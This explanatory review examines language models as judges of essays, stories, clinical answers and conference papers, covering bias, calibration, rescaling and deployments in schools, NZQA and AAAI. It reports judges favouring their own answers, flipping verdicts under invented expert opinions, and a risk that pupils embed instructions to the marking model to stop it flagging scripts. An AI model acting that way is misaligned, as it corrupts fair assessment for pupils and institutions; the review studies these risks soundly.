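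The gap between Llama and the people is smaller than those results suggest. Across the eleven qualities, Llama favoured the AI stories by 0.40 points on average and people favoured them by 0.14. On creativity, both favoured them by about 0.1. Llama's difference was statistically significant because its scores hardly varied, while people's varied a lot. But Llama also gave so many fives that the scale may have hidden a stronger preference.

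Translation could also explain some of the difference. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so many raters may have read them in a model's prose. If Llama was given the English originals, its input contained a difference in style that the translations had partly removed.

Llama's ratings were also a poor guide to which human-written stories people liked. On surprise, its ratings had almost no relationship to theirs. Each story had only about two human ratings, which would weaken any correlation, but Llama also gave nearly every story a four or five, so its ratings couldn't distinguish stories very well.

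Not all models prefer AI writing. Haverals and Martin's 13 models chose the AI version of a passage 49.4% of the time when it had no label, and the models that marked Durham's physics essays generally gave the AI-written scripts lower marks than people did. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, so its preference for AI writing may not be typical of current judges. Llama wasn't told who wrote the stories, so hiding the author can't remove such a preference. Rewriting all the stories in one style would show how much of the preference depends on the prose, but would also remove some of what makes a story good.

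### Instructions and other people's opinions

Asking a model to be strict lowers its scores and can also change which work scores higher. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate explanations by four models, then added three lines telling it to be a harsh but fair evaluator. Before the change, the four averages for coherence were between 4.84 and 4.89 out of five. With the strict instructions, three of them fell to between 4.31 and 4.50, while the average for GPT-OSS's own explanations fell to 3.63.

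The strict prompt spread the scores out, which makes the explanations easier to tell apart. But no people rated them, so the wider differences may not be more accurate. GPT-OSS may have found real faults in its own work, or scored it too harshly because of the instruction.

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can still affect the verdict, as it did in a quarter of Yagubyan's evenly matched cases. Averaging over several versions of a prompt reduces this sensitivity, provided that they all mean the same thing. A strict prompt and a lenient one set different standards, so the user has to decide which is appropriate.

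Stated opinions had a much larger effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No More Marking added the opinions of two invented experts to the prompt, and these experts always preferred the story that teachers had judged weaker. The model changed 75% of its verdicts, and its agreement with the teachers fell to 15%. An expert's opinion can be useful evidence, but a model that repeats the first marker's opinion can't give a school an independent second mark.

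Newer models appear to be less affected by this. Lukassen and colleagues told judges that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer, and none of the five 2026 models was biased by their standard. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts in 100 than expected by chance. Two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 more, so adapting a model into a cheaper judge can make it more susceptible again. A claimed majority may also be less persuasive than two experts, so the tests don't show how much models have improved.

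Users can avoid the problem by leaving other people's opinions out of the prompt. They have less control over the text being judged, which can be written to mislead the judge.

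## Whether the scores are calibrated, and how they can be corrected

A model judge that ranks essays correctly can still give misleading scores. Suppose it gives 100 essays a 7 out of 10, and examiners give the same essays an average of 6. A school that used the model's scores with a pass mark of 7 would pass all 100, including many that its examiners would fail.

A model can also give a confidence level with its verdict. If it reports 90% confidence in each of 100 pairwise comparisons and examiners agree with only 70 of its choices, it is overconfident.

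A model's confidence can be right on average without showing which works people disagree about. Suppose ten examiners all prefer the same essay in each of 50 pairs and split five to five on another 50 pairs. A model that picks the unanimous winners and reports 75% confidence every time would agree with a randomly chosen examiner on 75% of the pairs, so its confidence would be correct overall. But a school couldn't use that confidence to decide which essays need a second examiner.

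### The choice of scale

A model's scores depend partly on the scale in the prompt. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All raters could use fractions, so the scales differed only in their range. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the models' average score and the students'. This version of the measure falls when one group scores more harshly than the other, even if both rank the items in the same order.

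| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Quality of chat answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Agreement was closest on the 0–5 scale overall, but its small lead over 0–100 could be due to chance. Each task had only 25 items, so the best scale for any one task is even less certain. The human raters may also have caused part of the dip in agreement on the 0–10 scale. The average of the six men's scores had a reliability of 0.84 on that scale and 0.90 on 0–5, while the women's was 0.93 on both.

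The type of task mattered far more than the scale. The overall figures are high mostly because of tasks with fairly clear answers, and agreement was much weaker on the quality of summaries and chat answers.

Users also can't safely convert a model's scores from one scale to another. When Li and colleagues put each model's scores from the three scales on a common range, the intraclass correlation between scales averaged 0.95 for toxic text but only 0.74 for chat answers. Some of that inconsistency may be randomness between runs, because the models ran at a high temperature.

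### Scores weighted by their probabilities

A whole-number score doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. Some companies let users see the probabilities of the most likely next symbols in a reply, and users can calculate a finer score from these. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* gives an example on the REF's scale of 1 to 4. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.3, and "3" and "2" a probability of 0.1 each, with the rest going to symbols that aren't scores. Dividing each probability by their total of 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the weighted score is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4.

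The method is most useful when a model gives nearly every work the same score. For example, two articles in the study would both normally get a 3. One had a 99.7% chance of a 3 and almost no chance of a 4, for a weighted score of 2.997. The other had an 82% chance of a 3 and an 18% chance of a 4, for a weighted score of 3.18.

On 96,800 REF articles, weighting ChatGPT-4o mini's scores by their probabilities gave a slightly higher correlation with department means than averaging the scores from ordinary replies. Weighting was the best of the five methods tested in 24 of the 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles, but in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields. The prompt used for weighting did not let the model discuss the article before scoring it. Without the weighting, that prompt did worse than the ordinary one, so the gain came from the probabilities.

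Asking ChatGPT to state the probabilities itself was much less successful. In the health and life sciences, more than half of its replies gave the same figures: a 10% chance of a 1, 20% of a 2, 40% of a 3 and 30% of a 4. In its other replies to the same request about those articles, it gave a 3 the highest percentage more than 90% of the time, so the stated 40% didn't reflect how consistently it favoured that score. Scores weighted by the stated percentages also tracked the department means much less closely than scores from ordinary replies did.

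### Confidence where experts are unsure

Some evidence suggests that models are overconfident. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* cites a 2025 comparison in which ChatGPT-4o consistently overestimated its chance of being right, while people were more realistic. In another 2025 study, asking ChatGPT to justify an answer made it more confident whether or not the answer was correct. These studies tested answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence about judging essays.

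*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) looked at when judges decline to give a verdict. The researchers collected 19,000 answers from five models to 3,800 clinical questions. Ten physicians and nine model judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

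Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models that agreed most with the physicians, never abstained. This isn't necessarily overconfidence, since a physician may know little outside one specialty, while a model is trained on text about all of them. But on the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, Gemini disagreed with their majority on about 12% of the answers, and its output didn't indicate which verdicts were doubtful.

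Difficulty is also different from disagreement, because experts can all find a question hard and still agree. The earlier comparison of panels rating summaries gives more direct evidence about disagreement. The summaries that divided the models were mostly not the ones that divided people, so a user who wants to know where experts disagree still has to ask several experts.

### Instructions and anchor examples

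The simplest way to correct a lenient model is to tell it to be stricter. Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether suggestions for improving a website were useful. It approved 43% of the suggestions that people had rejected. Adding one sentence to the prompt to encourage conservative judgements raised its agreement with the majority of three people from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48.

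With only 43 suggestions, that gain amounts to roughly two verdicts. Switching to the newer GPT-5.5 raised kappa to 0.59. The researchers compare these figures with a kappa of 0.72 between people, but that seems to have been measured after the three people discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion it was 0.38, so the model may have been closer to an independent human judge than the comparison implies.

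Anchor examples give the model more information about the standard. The user puts a few works in the prompt with the scores people gave them, preferably from across the range of scores. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, added four such examples when models rated summaries. GPT-4o mini's correlation with the human average rose from 0.49 to 0.60, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.42 to 0.57.

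If the examples had only made the models harsher or more lenient, those correlations would have stayed the same, so the examples must also have changed how the models compared the summaries. But when GPT-4o judged emotional support for young people, four examples cut its agreement with the majority from 65% to 55%. At Durham, examples corrected the overall level of the models' marks but not how the models ranked the work.

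Anchors also don't guarantee that a model will score as reliably as a human. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, gave seven models scored sample answers as anchors before having them mark 120 pieces of writing by students of Chinese. Two trained human raters were still more reliable overall, though combining human and model scores improved reliability.

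### Rescaling against human marks

A user can also correct the scores after the model has given them. Suppose that examiners mark a random sample of 200 essays out of ten, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The model's marks on the same essays average 7, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. To give the model's marks the examiners' average and spread, the user applies this formula:

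corrected mark = 6 + (1.5 / 0.5) × (model's mark − 7)

A 7 becomes a 6, an 8 becomes a 9, and a 6.5 becomes a 4.5. This suits a school that wants about the right number of essays in each grade, but it magnifies the model's mistakes. If the model's marks correlate with the examiners' at 0.6, the best guess at an examiner's mark uses a slope of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 instead of 3. An 8 then becomes a 7.8 and a 6.5 becomes a 5.1.

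The gentler formula has a root-mean-square error of 1.2 marks, compared with 1.34 for the formula that matches the spread and 1.61 for the uncorrected marks. But it leaves the marks compressed, with a standard deviation of 0.9. No linear correction can give both the examiners' spread and the smallest error unless the model's marks correlate perfectly with theirs.

Rescaling a model's marks can't fix them if they rank the essays in the wrong order. In the next table, two models give the same five marks but to different essays, and the formula adjusts both sets of marks to match the spread of the examiners' marks.

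| | Examiners' average | Model A | Model A, rescaled | Model B | Model B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Essay 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Essay 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Essay 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Essay 5 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Rescaling makes Model A's marks match the examiners' exactly, but makes Model B's less accurate. Any formula that keeps higher marks above lower ones preserves the model's ranking of the essays, even if the formula is a curve. The best estimate of the examiners' marks from Model B's would be close to 6 for every essay, because Model B's marks contain almost no information about the examiners' views.

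### Rater models from psychometrics

Exam boards have long had to correct for harsh and lenient human markers, and researchers now apply the same statistics to models. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each essay and the severity of each rater together. For a pass-or-fail decision, it takes this form:

log odds of a pass = quality of the essay − difficulty of the task − severity of the rater

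Suppose an essay's quality is 1 and the task's difficulty is 0. A strict rater with a severity of 0.5 would pass the essay 62% of the time, an average rater with a severity of 0 would pass it 73% of the time, and a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 would pass it 82% of the time. On scales with several marks, the model adds a threshold for each mark, and the expected mark from an average rater is the essay's "fair average". *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) calculated fair averages for language learners' essays from the scores of 12 human raters, as a standard for judging other scores.

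To separate a rater's severity from the quality of the essays, we need raters to mark some of the same ones. This is easier to arrange with models than with people, because every model can mark every essay. *LLM Judges as Raters* used such a design to collect more than 100,000 scores, and tested whether a model's severity changed between versions. If it does, a correction fitted to the old version could be wrong for the new one.

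Some kinds of judge score much more strictly than others. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model was the most lenient scorer on both tasks and an older type of machine-learning system was the strictest. *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) compared ten models with human experts and found that some models showed smaller rater effects than others, but its sample was too small to rank them.

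These corrections depend on strong assumptions. According to *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025), the basic version assumes that every judge is competent and differs from the others only in severity. That version would fit OpRaise's models badly, because they scored weak work too high and strong work too low. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes extensions that relax some of the assumptions, for example by letting raters differ in consistency.

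An extended version might detect that one model's marks are mostly noise and give them less weight. But if most of the raters are models with the same mistaken preference, the analysis will count that preference as quality unless it includes enough human marks to distinguish the two.

### Combining many model scores with a few human ones

Sometimes a user needs only an average, such as the average writing score of a district's pupils. Calderon and colleagues cite several estimators that statisticians have developed for this purpose. In the basic method, the model scores every item and people mark a random sample. The user then corrects the model's average by the average difference between the human and model scores in that sample.

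Suppose the model from the rescaling example marks all 10,000 essays in a district and gives them an average of 7.1. On the random sample of 200, its average was 7.0 and the examiners' was 6.0, so the estimate for the district is 7.1 − 1.0 = 6.1. The margin of error is about ±0.18, compared with ±0.21 for the 200 human marks alone. Without the model, the same precision would require about 280 human marks.

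The gain depends on the correlation between the two sets of marks, which is 0.6 here. If it were zero, including the model's marks would make this simple estimate slightly less precise than using the human marks alone. In either case, the correction removes the model's average bias if the sample is random, but an individual pupil's mark could still be far too high or too low.

### Whether a model may replace a human rater

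None of these corrections shows whether the model's scores are good enough to use. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test compares the model with each human rater in turn. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 works:

1. Set aside one person's scores.
2. For each work, check whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model does at least nearly as well as the person. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts, because the model is cheaper.
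4. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

For example, the model might be at least as close as one expert on 70 of 100 essays, while the expert is at least as close as the model on 75. The model is five points behind, which is within the allowance of 20. The test then checks that the result is unlikely to be luck. A model can therefore pass without being as good as an expert.

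Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, most models passed on recognising the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on rating summaries or choosing the better of two chatbot conversations. With four examples, two models passed on rating summaries.

The summaries also showed a weakness in the measure of closeness. Mistral's model failed the test, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings, but they were at least as close as a human rater's 62% of the time, more often than any other model's. The researchers attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of the ratings, which can also give a small average error to a judge that always gives the same score.

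The original test needs the same people to rate many of the same works, which is rare in practice. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human scores for each work, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. It repeats this on many random samples of the works. The model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of 10% or more. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by up to 0.04.

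Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed when the models reasoned before answering. With the best prompt for each combination, 95 passed. Adding examples to the prompt didn't help overall, though it did in the 2025 study. The next table compares agreement among three people with agreement when a model replaces one of them.

| | Three people | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.6 Terra | With Qwen3-8B |
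|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Quality of prompts | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Preference between chat answers | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, but no model passed on persuasiveness. If a model's ratings were unrelated to people's, only one of the three pairs in each group would agree better than chance, and agreement would be about 0.10. Gemini's agreement was even lower, at 0.06, so it may also have used the scale very differently. Rescaling its ratings before the test might correct for that difference.

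Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with one another. Omar and colleagues found that even random answers could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and they advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among Durham's essay markers, and among many journal reviewers, is below that level.

A model can also pass by following the majority and ignoring a minority with different views. In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model raised agreement. This suits users who want a typical verdict, but it hides some of the spread of opinion. For users who want to keep that spread, the researchers offer a stricter version of the test that fails a model for raising agreement too much. They also suggest running the test separately for each group of raters.

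### Two checks against experts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, compared model graders with experts on four kinds of work, including 235 school essays that experts had scored from 1 to 6. With a plain rubric, GPT-4o's essay scores differed from the experts' by about 0.6 points on average. Three administrative assistants, who marked 47 of the essays after some training, differed by about 0.8 points.

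More elaborate methods mostly did no better. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria raised GPT-4o's error to about 0.8 points, and automatic optimisation of the prompt raised it to 1.7. Cao and colleagues had more success with separate attributes, but they fitted the weights to real reference verdicts. RAND used artificial examples that models had written and scored. This difference suggests that a small sample of real human scores helps more than a complicated prompt.

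RAND's study supports using a model in place of untrained graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. It doesn't show that the model matches experts, because the researchers didn't measure how far one expert's scores were from the others'. They also relied on average error, which favours cautious marking.

In the German medical study, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten, and the best panel of models did no better. This is strong evidence that Gemini could mark these answers about as well as a physician, although the judges had a reference answer to mark against, and stories have no reference answer.

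A judge can show good overall agreement and still favour its own answers. Gemini 3 Flash had written none of the answers, but five of the other judges had written some. Four of those five marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. A validation sample should therefore include the kinds of work the model will judge, including its own answers if it will mark them.

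## Results from schools, exam boards and conferences that use model judges

Schools, exam authorities and conferences now use model judges on far more work than any laboratory study covers. The verdicts can affect people's results, and writers may change their work once they know a model will read it, which experiments on old essays can't show. But organisations that use these systems often have no comparable group judged only by people, and the company that sells the system or the team that built it may be the one evaluating it.

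### From single marks to comparisons

Since 2017, No More Marking has assessed over 3 million pieces of writing from more than 2,000 schools in England and Wales by combining teachers' pairwise comparisons into a scale.

When No More Marking first tried language models, it asked them to mark each piece of work separately. The company's *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that the models agreed with the teachers' average mark in many cases, but a significant minority of their marks were far off, and some were baffling. Their marks were also poor predictors of the same pupils' results in another assessment. The company's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* gives a correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.7 or more for teachers' comparisons.

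In early 2025 the company had the models compare pairs instead, and judge every pair twice to cancel any preference for one position. Teachers still judge some of the pairs, and the company checks whether each teacher chose the piece with the higher AI score. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment* reported that the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 decisions by teachers in the first trial. Later in 2025, No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reported 83% agreement on 133,983 decisions about writing by pupils aged 11 to 14.

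In *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), Christodoulou and Wheadon, two of the company's leaders, write that two people agree about 85% of the time. If that figure compares two individual decisions, setting it against the AI's results is slightly unfair to people, because the AI's scores combine many verdicts on each piece.

### How easy pairs raise the percentage

Agreement of 83% can hide a lot of disagreement on close pairs. No More Marking also published how far apart the two pieces were when a teacher and the AI disagreed, and this allows a rough estimate. The scores have a standard deviation of about 40 points. If they follow a normal distribution and the company pairs pieces at random, the results break down like this:

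| Gap between the two pieces | Share of all pairs (estimate) | Share of disagreements | Agreement between AI and teachers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 points | 21% | 50% | 59% |
| 16 to 45 points | 36% | 40% | 81% |
| More than 45 points | 43% | 10% | 96% |

On the closest fifth of pairs, the AI and the teachers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Teachers probably disagree with one another on many of these pairs too, so the low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the AI judged badly. But the same AI would have a lower overall agreement rate on an assessment with more close pairs.

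High agreement on pairs is also compatible with modest agreement on marks. If two judges' scores are normally distributed and correlate at ρ, the share of random pairs that they put in the same order is:

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Agreement of 83% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86. If two examiners' marks correlated at that level, with the same average and a standard deviation of ten marks, the examiners would put only about 60% of essays in the same ten-mark band. OpRaise's models reached a similar 63% at Cambridge, although their rank correlations were much lower than 0.86.

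Comparison also avoids the score compression that made some models' single marks nearly useless for awarding grades. Combining many comparisons averages out some of the judge's random errors.

School writing may be easier to rank than university essays because pupils' basic skills vary so much. In a No More Marking history assessment of just over 4,000 pupils, where subject knowledge also counted, agreement fell to 77%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 by the same formula.

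### Schools that chose AI judges

For one assessment of seven- and eight-year-olds, almost half of the schools chose AI judges and the rest used only teachers. The average score was 493 in both groups, but the standard deviation was 39 in the AI group and 46 in the teacher-only group. The AI group therefore had fewer very high and very low scores, and the company doesn't know why.

In what Christodoulou and Wheadon call a natural experiment, some schools used AI judges and others used human judges. The schools chose which to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Assigning schools at random would have been much more informative. Equal averages in the two groups also don't show that the AI ranked the pupils well.

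Following pupils over time gives better evidence. In the first trial, 2,297 pupils had also taken a similar assessment the previous September, and their two scores correlated at 0.65. This shows that the AI's scores reflected something lasting about the pupils' writing, which the earlier single marks captured less well. The company had previously found a correlation of 0.58 between two human-judged assessments, but the intervals and tasks differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI was better than teachers.

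### Who was wrong in the largest disagreements

In 324 of the 133,983 decisions, the teacher chose the piece that the AI had scored more than 80 points lower. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after every assessment, and reports that most happened because a teacher pressed the wrong button or misjudged a piece with bad handwriting. In some cases the company asked the teachers to look again, and they accepted that the AI was probably right.

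These explanations are plausible, since a tired teacher can easily click the wrong side of the screen. But the company sells the AI judging, so a blind review by outsiders would be more convincing. Reviewing disagreements also can't uncover mistakes that teachers and the AI both make.

At No More Marking, the models judge a typed version of each handwritten piece, which a separate AI step produces. The company acknowledges in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that this step sometimes improves the writing by adding sense that the pupil's version lacked, which can lead to a wrong verdict. It attributes these errors to the transcription rather than the judging, but they still affect the pupil's score.

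A teacher who commented on that article had noticed the same problem. The teacher's school was considering limiting AI to half of the judgements on its youngest writers, to help catch transcription errors and because staff had found that they saw too little of their pupils' writing when AI did most of the judging.

The company recommends that teachers make 10% of the judgements, which is enough for them to see every piece twice. For public exams in England, Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* confirms that the exams regulator's rules don't allow AI to be the only means of deciding a student's mark.

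### New Zealand's national writing test

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) uses AI to mark a writing test that is part of the literacy requirement for national school qualifications. It used a commercial system in 2025 and first used its own in May 2026. According to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, automated marking and other changes meant results were returned 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner in 2025 than in 2024.

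NZQA's system uses DeBERTa-v3-Large, a language model much smaller than those behind chatbots. NZQA trained it on scripts that people had marked and retrains it after each round of tests. One version marks the shorter answers and another marks the longer ones. The results therefore show how well a model can learn one test's standard from thousands of examples. They are not evidence about how a chatbot given only a marking prompt would judge an essay.

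NZQA commissioned two reviews from the New Zealand Council for Educational Research. In *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026) tested the system on 2025 scripts before it went live. Its average weighted kappa with human markers was 0.717. The reviewers call this better than the agreement between two people, which they put at about 0.6. But that figure comes from other writing tests, and the review doesn't compare two human markers on the same scripts.

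The second review, *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026), covers the first live use. Markers who couldn't see the system's scores gave 32,406 answers a score from 0 to 4 for each of accuracy, content, language and structure. The system gave the same score as the markers 79.6% of the time and was within one point 99.8% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.763. For the total out of 16, kappa was 0.872, although only 40.1% of the totals matched exactly.

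The exact-match rates on single elements overstate the system's skill because some scores were very common. For content on one question, markers gave 77% of the answers a 3, so always giving a 3 would have done nearly as well as the system, which matched the markers 83.5% of the time. For accuracy on the same question, always giving the most common score would have matched only 48% of the time, and the system matched 68%. The kappas are a better guide, and they show that the system had learned a good deal about both content and accuracy.

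The separate scores may be less useful as feedback. The system's scores for content, language and structure correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the markers' scores. Random errors in the markers' scores would lower their correlations, so the difference doesn't prove that the markers distinguished the three qualities much better. But a pupil who receives three almost identical scores learns little about what to improve.

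### Which scripts people check

People mark about 30% of the scripts, or roughly 16,500. NZQA selects them in three groups:

- about 5,500 that the system flags as doubtful or as raising a safety concern, including some that are off the topic
- up to 1,000 to which the system gave very low or very high scores
- about 10,000 near the boundary between passing and failing.

NZQA has people check the 30% of scripts where a mistake would matter most. The agreement figures therefore come from an unusual set of scripts, and Dong and Darr warn against applying them to all the answers. They recommend also checking a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, so that NZQA can estimate how accurate the marks are on the 70% that nobody currently checks.

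They also suggest that NZQA could have fewer boundary scripts marked, or show markers the system's scores for review. The second option would save time but weaken the check, because markers who see a score first may be drawn towards it. Their agreement would then be poorer evidence that the score was right.

### Differences between groups of pupils

Both reviews compared the system's scores with the markers' scores for girls and boys, Māori and non-Māori pupils, Pacific and non-Pacific pupils, and pupils at schools with different levels of socioeconomic disadvantage. Dong and Darr found no substantial extra bias. The table gives the differences in average score, on a 0-to-4 scale, for the longer question in the second week of the May 2026 test.

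| | Gap in markers' scores | Gap in system's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Girls above boys | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| Non-Māori above Māori pupils | 0.093 | 0.121 |
| Non-Pacific above Pacific pupils | 0.124 | 0.162 |
| Least above most disadvantaged schools | 0.221 | 0.276 |

These discrepancies are small but consistent. Across all four questions, the system's gap was wider than the markers' in 23 of the review's 24 such comparisons. Many of the comparisons involve the same pupils, so they aren't all independent evidence. Still, the pattern deserves attention, because the system might give slightly too much weight to features of writing that differ between the groups.

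The comparison also can't detect a bias that the system has learned from the markers.

### One AI review for every paper

AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, tested AI reviewing on real submissions in 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review for the 2026 conference received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system finished all the AI reviews within a day. OpenAI donated the computing, which cost less than a dollar per paper.

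The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn, using web search and running code where that helped. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation to accept or reject, so the pilot can't show whether the system would have ranked the papers as the committee did.

Authors and committee members could rate individual reviews in a survey, which drew 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest leads were for finding technical errors (0.67 points) and for raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria because respondents thought they overemphasized minor issues, contained more technical errors of their own and included slightly more bad suggestions.

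The sizes of these leads are uncertain because a different mix of people rated each kind of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors may rate a human review harshly if it contributed to their paper's rejection, which would make the AI reviews look better in the combined figures. Committee members also favoured the AI reviews, but by a smaller margin. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

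Approval of a review mostly shows that readers found its comments useful, and is much weaker evidence that the reviewer could tell an important paper from a competent but minor one. In the written responses, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they misjudged papers' novelty, significance and likely impact. Among committee members, 49.4% thought the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

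Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers from the previous year's conference, into which a model had inserted 783 errors. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It was weakest on errors about a paper's significance. The stage that looked for these found 53%, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so the system sometimes found an error and then left it out of the review. These results fit the survey and support using such reviews more to find faults than to decide which papers are best.

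Every paper in the pilot received an AI review, so there was no control group to show whether the AI reviews led to better decisions. NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment with a control group. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work alone or with access to a language model.

### How people write for a model judge

Some evidence suggests that people change their work when they expect a model to judge it. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the others that a graduate student would. In both groups, a caption in the top 30% earned a dollar.

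| | Told a person would judge | Told ChatGPT would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's average score (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' average score (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote more in less time and pasted in text about twice as often, which suggests that more of them used outside help such as a chatbot. ChatGPT didn't score their captions higher, but the graduate students did slightly, apparently because they rewarded length and pasted text.

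Almog and colleagues conclude that quality fell, because both ChatGPT and the graduate students scored these captions lower than captions of the same length by the other group. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that length and pasting changed. The judge people expected affected how much they wrote, so comparing captions of equal length no longer compares two random groups. The task also mattered far less to the writers than an exam or a research paper would.

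People may also emphasise different qualities when they expect AI to assess them. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that such people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. In one study, they rated their approach to a task as more analytical than did people who expected a human assessor or no assessment. This seemed to be mainly because they believed that AI values analysis over intuition.

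Most of these studies used imagined applications to colleges or employers. In a pilot on a freelancing website, 278 people applied for what they believed was a real job, and the difference was similar. On a scale from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical), those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves 4.41 and the others 4.02, though the researchers couldn't guarantee that the two groups were random. None of the studies tested essays, but a pupil with the same belief might write a drier story for a model than for a teacher.

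Researchers can also use a model to revise their papers before review. ICML, another machine learning conference, offered authors private AI feedback before its 2026 deadline, and about 4,500 papers received it. This feedback may improve papers, but if reviewers' models reward the same features that authors' models recommend, a paper's score could rise by more than its quality does. Some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that authors would write to suit the AI.

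Schools have less evidence on whether people can trick model judges. Christodoulou has tried to think of ways to win an undeserved high score from No More Marking's AI judges and hasn't found one. She and Wheadon say they still need to study attempts to trick the AI and the AI's effects on teaching. Dong and Darr warn that pupils in New Zealand who know about the AI might write instructions to it in their answers. A language model flags doubtful scripts for a human to mark, and such an instruction could stop it from flagging one.

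No More Marking relies on its teachers to catch tricks like this, since they see every piece twice. A teacher would easily spot an instruction addressed to the AI. Gradual changes, such as a whole year group learning to write longer or more formulaic essays, would be harder to notice. To detect them, an exam authority could have people mark a random sample of scripts each year without seeing the model's scores. If the model's marks rose over several years while the human marks stayed level, pupils would probably be learning what earns high marks from the model.
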